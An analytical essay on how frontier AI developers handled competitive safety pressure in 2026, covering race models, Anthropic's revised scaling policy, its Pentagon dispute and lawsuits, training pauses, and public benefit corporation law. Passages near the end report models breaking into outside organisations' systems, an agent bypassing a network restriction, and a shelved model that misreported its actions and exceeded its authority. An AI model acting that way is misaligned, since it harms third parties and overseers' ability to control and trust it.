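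In one equilibrium, firms that are level with each other pause when they are slightly above the threshold but race when they are far above it. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

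Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in this model. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the reverse because they modeled a single race, where seeing a close rival gives a firm reason to hurry. When the competition is long and repeated, a firm that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell whether the rival is keeping to the slower pace.

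Gan's model splits the incentive to race into impatience, the danger imposed on others, and the contest for the prize. A higher λ addresses the second part, but two firms whose boards both worried about outsiders would still compete for the prize.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W represents enmity. The paper sets the safety level at 0.85 for a country that races and 1 for one that stops. If two evenly matched countries both stop, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that broke the moratorium and was certain to win would get 0.85, which is better only if W is above 0.3. Stopping can therefore benefit both countries if losing safely is not much worse than winning safely.

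These results come from two-player races, so they may understate how hard it is for half a dozen companies to cooperate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among the limitations of its model of a race to artificial general intelligence, along with the assumption that players cannot speed up safety research by spending more on it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

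Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. At the time, this commitment did not depend on what its rivals did.

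Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. A revision in October 2024 made the tests more flexible and dropped the idea that the board should approve them in advance, but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

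The third version took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it "cannot commit to following" the second list alone. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year:

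- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

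Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. The policy's rationale is that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

This closely matches the replacement calculation. A company far ahead faces a low r, and careful competitors have already done what a joint agreement would require. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise only where r is high. The second commitment also gives rivals a small incentive to be careful, which an unconditional pause would not, because their caution now obliges Anthropic to be careful too.

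Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It said tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It also said governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. One company might be unable to put some higher-level safeguards in place alone, it added, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition".

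But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. It had met the ASL-3 requirements alone at a reasonable cost. This means it gave up the promise before keeping it became very expensive. The company answers that it would otherwise have had to define the higher levels so loosely that it could always comply, and that it preferred to be open about the problem.

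Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. It is also harder to hold the company to its new promises than to unconditional ones, because outsiders must trust Anthropic's own judgement of how far ahead it is and how safe its competitors are.

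In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. It already had this freedom, which leaves the decision with the people the original promise was meant to bind.

### What the board and the trust could do about it

Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, the trustees had no veto over the rewrite. The trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April. Neither the policy nor the announcement records what the trustees advised.

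The rewrite gave the trustees one new power to check the argument from replacement. Anthropic must now publish regular Risk Reports on its models. Normally the chief executive and the safety officer approve these reports, then inform the board and the trust. But if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely on the grounds that its systems add little to the danger other companies already create, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Trustees with no shares can then question whether r is as high as managers say. In April, Anthropic also gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. The board could remove these powers by changing the policy again, and would only have to consult the trustees first.

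### Whether a careful company can raise the standard

Amodei responds to the argument about rivals by saying that they follow a careful company's example, an effect he calls a "race to the top". In the replacement calculation, this would make r negative. If each dollar of outside harm that the developer prevented led rivals to prevent another dollar, r would be −1, and the board would need a λ of only 0.06 to approve the $2 billion of safety work.

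*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how one company's responsible practices can influence its competitors through recruiting. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

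In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's lead pushes other developers to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and that the safety gains don't justify the race if even the best company's safety is inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for Amodei's view. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic claims some credit for both, although governments were asking for such policies at the time, as Britain's did before its AI safety summit in November 2023. GovAI says the companies' frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. Developers covered by these laws must now write and publish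 frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

An unconditional duty to stop did not spread in the same way. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework revision that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first acknowledge the change publicly. By February 2026, two of the leading developers had made some of their commitments depend on what competitors did. Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

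In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman soon said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By December, Mowshowitz thought that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both wanted to protect trade secrets. OpenAI followed quickly, but the practice takes the companies little time, and both appear to have weakened the part that was inconvenient.

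### What the companies say they cannot do alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. It said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explained that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a pause. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

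*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. Meta's chief AI scientist signed the letter on the same day Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). An agreement limited to the companies that welcomed the idea would have left out at least one large competitor, Meta.

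*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sorts its proposed steps by who could take them. Anthropic could admit embedded evaluators on its own. Common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress would require the other companies to take part. They would also need government support, because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. States would have to take the last step, coordinating with authoritarian governments.

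Such statements are weak evidence that a company cannot slow down, because a company that was merely unwilling would say the same. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training during 2026 without an agreement. A company is more persuasive when it asks for a law that would bind it, but such a law could still favour whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

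Amodei's November essay calls for a law requiring developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, so that people have time to study the model. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and will still use models it judges safe for security and safety research during that time.

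## What the companies did in 2026 when safety was costly

Several times in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accepted a loss or a delay and gave safety as the reason, although no agreement with rivals required them to. These decisions are the best available test of whether unusual governance changes what a company does. A company that gives no weight to outsiders will still take any precaution that saves it money, so in the model above, a decision is evidence of a λ above zero only if the company expected to be worse off for making it.

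In the table, "unknown" means that it is unclear whether a board, committee or trust took part. It does not mean that none did.

| Decision | Known cost | Who took it | Formal governance power used | An ordinary company that did the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (February) | A $200 million contract, plus billions in other business by its own estimate | Its leaders | Unknown; directors chosen by the trust held half the seats | None known |
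| OpenAI pauses some training (August and September) | Two weeks in August, longer for its largest run; the September pause had no end date | The company; approvals unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Anthropic pauses some training and outside evaluations (summer) | Several weeks | The company; approvals unknown | Unknown | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | An October launch; no figure published | The company; its head of safety systems gave the reasons | Unknown | Meta delayed a model |
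| Meta delays a Muse model (made public in September) | A later launch; no figure published | The company; Mark Zuckerberg gave the reasons | Meta has no mission guardian | Meta is an ordinary company |

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had no general objection to military work, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its dispute with the department was about an externality, because the people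 whom such uses would harm have no say in the contract.

The Defense Department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use" of its products. Anthropic refused in a statement on February 26, and the next day President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk. His department ordered them removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this designation, which is more common for foreign adversaries (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

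The contract itself was a small loss. Two weeks before the refusal, Anthropic had put its annual revenue rate at $14 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), so the contract's $200 million equaled about five days' sales. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and $200 million was little more than one day's sales.

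The ban on contractors using Claude in military work could cost Anthropic far more, because a company that must certify its compliance may find it simpler to drop Claude altogether. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation, Adevărul reports. That is a litigant's own estimate, and no court has confirmed it. Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation among the company's risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

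Anthropic's business still grew very fast. By May, its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, and investors valued it at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. The refusal may have slowed this growth or attracted customers, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals. Judging the decision depends on what Anthropic's leaders expected in February. They could not have known how the year would go, but they had a financial cushion from raising $30 billion two weeks earlier.

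It is also uncertain how much the refusal protected anyone. If the Pentagon could buy a similar model from a company with looser terms, then r, the share of the harm that rivals replace, was high. But it was probably below 1. Former national security officials who support Anthropic in court point out that the Pentagon is still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, which suggests that other suppliers had no full substitute.

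### The two court cases

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the broader measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a company enforcing its contract's limits in good faith does not fit that definition.

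The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The federal appeals court in Washington first refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, partly because it saw Anthropic's likely harm as mainly financial. On September 25 it upheld the ban two to one. Judge Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. He read the law as applying to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its own product does not pose the kind of danger the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

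The California judgment remains in effect, but it does not lift the Pentagon's ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

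If the ruling stands, it makes restraint more expensive for every developer that sells to the government. Seventeen former national security officials from both parties made this argument in an October filing, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation. In the invented example, the developer needed a λ of 0.11 to accept a $2 billion precaution. If the government punished the precaution in a way that cost the developer another $3 billion in lost business, it would need a λ of 0.44.

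### Whether conviction or structure made the difference

OpenAI faced the same government with a more elaborate corporate structure than Anthropic's. Goldblatt treats the episode as a test of that structure and concludes that OpenAI failed it. OpenAI "did not visibly resist" the government's demands, while Anthropic, with fewer formal controls, had a leader prepared to risk the business. Goldblatt attributes the difference to leaders' conviction rather than corporate structure.

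The timing supports this view, because Amodei and his colleagues refused in February, before either of the controls described in the prospectus was fully in place. Directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust held half the seats on Anthropic's board but not yet a majority, so they could not have carried a vote to refuse on their own. The founders did not yet have their 50.1% vote either, because Anthropic planned to issue that share just before it completed its public offering in November.

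A comparison of two companies in one dispute can't isolate the effect of corporate form. OpenAI may have objected in private. Its new structure was also only four months old, and nothing in it clearly covered this decision. The list of decisions that need the OpenAI Foundation's approval leaves out military contracts, and it is debatable whether a surveillance clause counts as one of the safety and security matters on which directors must ignore profit. Goldblatt similarly argues that the structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". If so, OpenAI's controls were designed for other decisions, and the dispute doesn't show what would have happened if they had covered the contract.

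One can also argue that structure mattered, because leaders can act on their convictions only if nobody can stop them. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had put in $8 billion through convertible notes by the end of 2025, according to AllMind. These are loans that can later turn into shares, and lenders normally have no vote on who sits on the board, so Amazon was in a poor position to punish directors who angered the government. Anthropic was also already a public benefit corporation when the dispute began, so its board could openly defend the refusal as a benefit to outsiders without having to call it good business.

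OpenAI's leaders had at least as much freedom from investors as Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter conclude that fiduciary duties hardly constrain the people who control OpenAI, because the duties require them to ignore investors on safety and allow them to put the mission first on everything else. Freedom from investors therefore cannot explain why the companies behaved differently, though Anthropic may still have needed it to refuse. Testing this would require a case in which a company's leaders wanted to refuse such a demand and its investors overruled them, and no such case is known.

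A founder with enough votes can have the same freedom at an ordinary company. Mark Zuckerberg could turn down a government contract at Meta without fearing that the other shareholders would dismiss him. Anthropic's structure and its leaders' convictions also share an origin, because the people who left OpenAI partly over safety designed the company and still run it. Until someone else is in charge, even a much larger set of disputes might not show whether the structure or the convictions influenced the company's decisions.

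### The pauses and Meta's delay

The other decisions in the table followed a spring and summer in which models being tested broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests.

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until August 28. After a further incident on September 20, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, Press Trust of India reported. The company would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

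Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 31 post. It had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. Its published safety policy allowed this, but since February had committed the company to delays only in narrow circumstances, so the pause looks discretionary.

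The pause had no obvious effect on Anthropic's sales. Mowshowitz noted that quarterly revenue grew by "only" about 45% in the third quarter. He thought the company had struggled against OpenAI, but he attributed this to the quality of its models and customers' complaints about data retention. Pausing research would mostly affect sales in later quarters anyway.

In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was arguing at the time that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had an interest in presenting Meta as already careful. His account still shows that a company like Meta, which has neither a public benefit charter nor a mission guardian, can postpone a frontier model. It is weak evidence of whether Meta would accept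 as much delay as OpenAI or Anthropic, because none of the three has published what its decision cost.

The table omits one shutdown because Anthropic did not choose it. On June 12, three days after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and did not restore access until the government lifted the controls on June 30, according to AllMind. It publicly disputed the order's basis but obeyed. Goldblatt had this kind of pressure in mind when he warned that no private company's governance can withstand a determined state.

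### The shelved model

OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether a model does what people want, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest about what it had done, carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe.

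OpenAI cancelled a launch just before its annual conference for developers, a market where it competes directly with Anthropic. It lost less than a company with nothing else to sell would have. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and more models were due soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

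A company that cared only about profit might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authority and in telling users about its work, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Both faults would hurt paying customers first. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts, for example, wants to know what the agent did. Waiting also benefits outsiders, since an agent that exceeds its instructions may end up in somebody else's system, but OpenAI had a reason to wait even without considering them.

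Jain also described a trade-off. A model that stops to ask about everything is less useful, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness. How to balance the two is a matter of judgement, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could have had a view on it.

### Whether any board, committee or trust took part

The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra by Rai, Israel National News and Reporter.gr quote Jain but do not mention OpenAI's directors or the committee. Managers may have made the decision alone, or the committee may have asked for it. It is also possible that the release needed the committee's approval and the committee made clear that it would refuse.

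Press silence about the committee is weak evidence that it did not act. The public did not learn about earlier delays requested by its chair, Zico Kolter, until he testified under oath in May. If the committee works this way, news reports about a cancelled launch would not mention its role.

A power to block releases can also work when nobody uses it. If managers expect the committee to say no, they will withdraw a weak model before asking. The number of formal vetoes is therefore a poor measure of the committee's influence, since there would be very few whether managers feared the committee or ignored it. Paul Christiano joined the committee in the same month that OpenAI shelved the model, but no public evidence connects the two events.

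It is also unclear whether Anthropic's summer pause ever came before its board, or whether the trustees heard of it in advance. Directors chosen by the trust again held only three of the six occupied seats during the pause. They could have blocked a motion to continue, but would have needed a fourth vote to pass one to stop.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could force OpenAI to hand over records of who decided what that summer, much as Elon Musk's lawsuit produced Kolter's testimony.

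### Other reasons for caution

Fear of lawsuits and regulation would explain the pauses of August and September even if governance played no part. After models had broken into other companies' systems, a second incident was likely to bring heavier penalties than the first. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a further warning that failing to manage safety risks could damage the company's brand and results. California did not sue OpenAI until November, too late to have caused the pauses, but a company could have foreseen the risk of a suit.

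Fear of the government cannot explain Anthropic's refusal in February, because the government was demanding fewer safeguards. A desire to keep customers probably doesn't explain it either, at least for the part of the business that depended on defence contractors. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that months later the company still saw the government's attitude as a threat to its customer relationships.

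Staff may have mattered more in the summer. When OpenAI stopped training a few weeks after the open letter from employees of frontier developers, its managers knew that many of the people doing the work shared the concern. Employees had brought back a chief executive in 2023, and their power could also make a pause easier to order. But there is no report that staff demanded the pauses.

Rivalry can also make caution attractive. Variant's *AI Governance*, an article by a venture capital firm, observes that Anthropic called for a slowdown when it was the most valuable developer, and that a joint slowdown would have kept its competitors behind it. Variant argues that acting on a mission is straightforward when it is also profitable. That is a fair objection to treating the call as a sacrifice, but it applies less well to a company that pauses its own work while its rivals continue.

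The February refusal is therefore the strongest evidence that a frontier developer gave weight to outsiders' interests at the expense of its own. The company's leaders defied their largest potential customer and risked losing more than the contract. They had no obvious commercial reason to do so, although they may have hoped that a reputation for firmness would help the company later. The pauses and the shelved model are weaker evidence because several selfish motives would have led to the same decisions.

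### The harm that came first

At least four outside organisations, including Hugging Face, had suffered break-ins before either company announced a pause. Anthropic's models broke into the other three during badly configured evaluations that dated back to April, according to a July 2026 report by Anadolu Agency. Rai adds that an experimental OpenAI model gained access to an Australian health system's database, but does not say when.

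OpenAI had warning signs in May and late June, before the July attack. Pausing at either point would have meant losing a few weeks of testing. OpenAI paused in August, after the damage, and the effects of the pause did not last. Twenty-three days after the company restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run bypassed a network restriction and sent queries to an outside chatbot.

These incidents don't show that every internal control failed. Incidents that safety teams prevent rarely become public, so nobody can compare the number of break-ins that happened with the number prevented. The companies also disclosed several of the incidents themselves, and a developer that disclosed less would look safer than it was.

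But the incidents do show a gap between OpenAI's standard of care for models it ships and its standard for models it keeps inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". OpenAI had not shipped the models that attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face was not a user of them.

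## The view that a public benefit structure is unnecessary

Meta delayed a model over safety concerns in 2026 without a public benefit charter or a mission guardian. If an ordinary company can do that, perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic don't need their unusual forms. Critics of the public benefit corporation (PBC) support this view with three different claims:

- The form adds no legal freedom, because ordinary directors may already spend money on safety. The law professor Thomas Joo takes this position, and Fisch and Davidoff Solomon take a related one.
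- Good outcomes have other causes. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME in 2024 that no corporate structure is adequate for governing AI and that governments must issue binding rules. Others point to customers, courts or founders.
- The form misleads people. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, write that such structures "might sound civic-minded, but in practice work as accountability shields".

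Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### Are ordinary directors already free to be careful?

Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to boards unless there is fraud or self-dealing, so Joo argues that a duty to enrich shareholders has no force. *Toward a More Comprehensive Understanding of the Benefit Corporation* (2025) also describes ordinary corporations and nonprofits as effective forms for a business with a social purpose. It traces the demand for new forms to a few court opinions, chiefly the Craigslist ruling.

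A public benefit structure does seem unnecessary for much of what an AI company spends on safety. The board of an ordinary company could justify the $2 billion of safety work in the invented example on the grounds that it might prevent lawsuits and keep customers. But such decisions must ultimately serve stockholder value, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Yosifon (2026) states the limit more strictly in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, saying that the law forbids directors to sacrifice profit for any other goal.

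Joo and Yosifon disagree less than they seem to, since a rule can exist even if courts rarely enforce it. *A Strong First Step* (2026), a reply to Joo, concedes that directors who ignored the rule would be unlikely to suffer for it. But company lawyers still cite the rule when they advise boards, and companies often behave as if it were fully enforceable. If so, the PBC form changes the advice directors receive, even where it would not change the outcome of a lawsuit. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

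Fisch and Davidoff Solomon focus more on who chooses directors than on what directors may do. Shareholders elect the board of a PBC as they do in an ordinary company, so its commitment to public benefit is only as strong as their willingness to give up money. Their example is the online marketplace Etsy, which was listed, held B Lab's certificate and intended to become a PBC. When it missed its earnings targets, activist shareholders forced it to drop the certificate and the plan. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon conclude that, without a more definite and enforceable purpose, listed PBCs will probably operate like other listed companies.

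That conclusion applies to a PBC whose ordinary shareholders elect the board, but not to OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints the directors, or Anthropic, where the trust and the founders choose them. The argument therefore suggests that a PBC charter needs backing from something like a mission guardian, but leaves open whether the guardians work.

### When the company is for sale

The best reply to the claim that a public benefit structure is redundant concerns takeovers. An ordinary board can usually justify a costly precaution by arguing that it benefits stockholders in the long run. It cannot make that argument when the stockholders are about to sell all their shares for cash, because they will have no long-run stake in the company.

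The leading case began in 1985, when Pantry Pride, a company controlled by the financier Ronald Perelman, made a hostile bid for the cosmetics maker Revlon. Revlon's directors favoured another buyer, partly because it promised to protect Revlon's debt holders. In 1986 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that once a sale of the company had become inevitable, the directors had to get stockholders the best price, an obligation lawyers call the Revlon duty. The directors could not favour the debt holders at the stockholders' expense.

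Suppose an AI developer's board has decided to sell the company and has two cash offers. One buyer offers $100 a share and would keep the safety team. The other offers $105 and would dismiss the team, which would add an expected $20 of harm to outsiders per share. An ordinary board has to take the $105, but a PBC's board may take the $100. It would prefer the lower offer if λ, the weight it gives to outsiders' losses, were above a quarter.

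The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the point with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by La Nación, that even if the directors had thought Musk was "the wrong guy to police the public square", refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's value. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might have had to consider more than the price.

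Gadinis's example somewhat overstates how helpless an ordinary board is. Delaware law doesn't force directors to sell whenever a bidder offers a premium, and Twitter's board adopted a poison pill before it agreed to the deal. But to keep refusing, the directors would have had to argue that stockholders would do better by waiting, and in Gadinis's version their own advisers disagreed. The example also understates how much a PBC's board depends on its stockholders. Twitter's stockholders cast nearly all their votes in favour of the sale. If a PBC's board had refused such an offer, stockholders like these could have elected directors who would accept it.

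Until 2026, no Delaware court had said in a written decision whether the Revlon duty applies to PBCs. The question arose in a lawsuit over MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025 the company was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted a deal that would raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued because the committee had not sought the best price. The Court of Chancery dismissed their case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, on July 29, 2026. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarised the ruling as saying that directors of a PBC "can and must" balance the three interests named in the statute even when control changes hands.

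The ruling confirms that the public benefit form adds a legal freedom, but it barely addresses outsiders, because the plaintiffs complained only about the price and not about how the committee had weighed the students' interests. The court also left open whether it might examine some sales by PBCs more closely in future.

The difference between the two forms may also be shrinking. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that Delaware amended another section of its corporation law, section 144, in 2025. That section now generally protects a deal that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence, whatever the company's form. The judge said he would almost certainly have dismissed the MPower case under section 144 too. An ordinary board that took the $100 offer might escape liability, although its lawyers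 would still advise it to take the $105 offer.

For now, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needs this freedom much. Nobody can sell OpenAI without the Foundation's approval, and the seven co-founders hold a majority of Anthropic's general vote. The freedom could matter more at Anthropic once the founders' share lapses and a bidder can buy a majority of the general vote.

### What else could make a company careful

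The most obvious alternative to a public benefit structure is pressure from customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Dario Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so safety and commercial success go together. This works for faults that customers notice. A bank will pay more for an agent that honestly reports what it did with the accounts. But it has no reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make a pathogen, and some customers would pay for fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that competition from Chinese open models, which will probably answer anything, might lead American developers to rethink their guardrails. Amodei doesn't think customers are enough either. He told TIME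 that markets handle many things well, but that AI also has externalities and he wanted the company equipped to deal with them.

A company may also act carefully to protect its reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies partly to create this reputational pressure. The pressure has little effect on a company that doesn't mind a bad grade, and DuPont's history suggests that it hardly deters harm that stays hidden for decades.

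Investors could push for caution once a developer lists its shares. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues that they would want to know whether the company can supervise its AI agents, because its profits depend on those agents. Savage Minds' *Anthropic’s IPO* argues instead that once millions of pension savers own the shares, a vast group of investors will resist any proposal to slow down. Both could be right, since investors gain from precautions that protect the share price and lose from those that lower it.

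Courts can address some harms that customers ignore. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly released ChatGPT while hiding serious risks. It was the first such case brought by a state, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*. Furlong (2025), in *$1.5 Billion Speed Bump*, doubts that such cases change much. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied unlawfully, less than 1% of the company's value. Facebook's shares rose after a $5 billion federal fine in 2019 because investors had feared worse.

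However, deterrence depends on whether the penalty exceeds what the company gained by breaking the law, not on how it compares with the company's total value. Anthropic's settlement came to roughly $3,000 a book, many times the price of buying a copy. Liability can deter quite well when the victims are easy to identify and the loss is easy to count, but much less well when the loss is too large to pay. Savage Minds points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on money being able to repair the harm afterwards, which it cannot do after a catastrophe.

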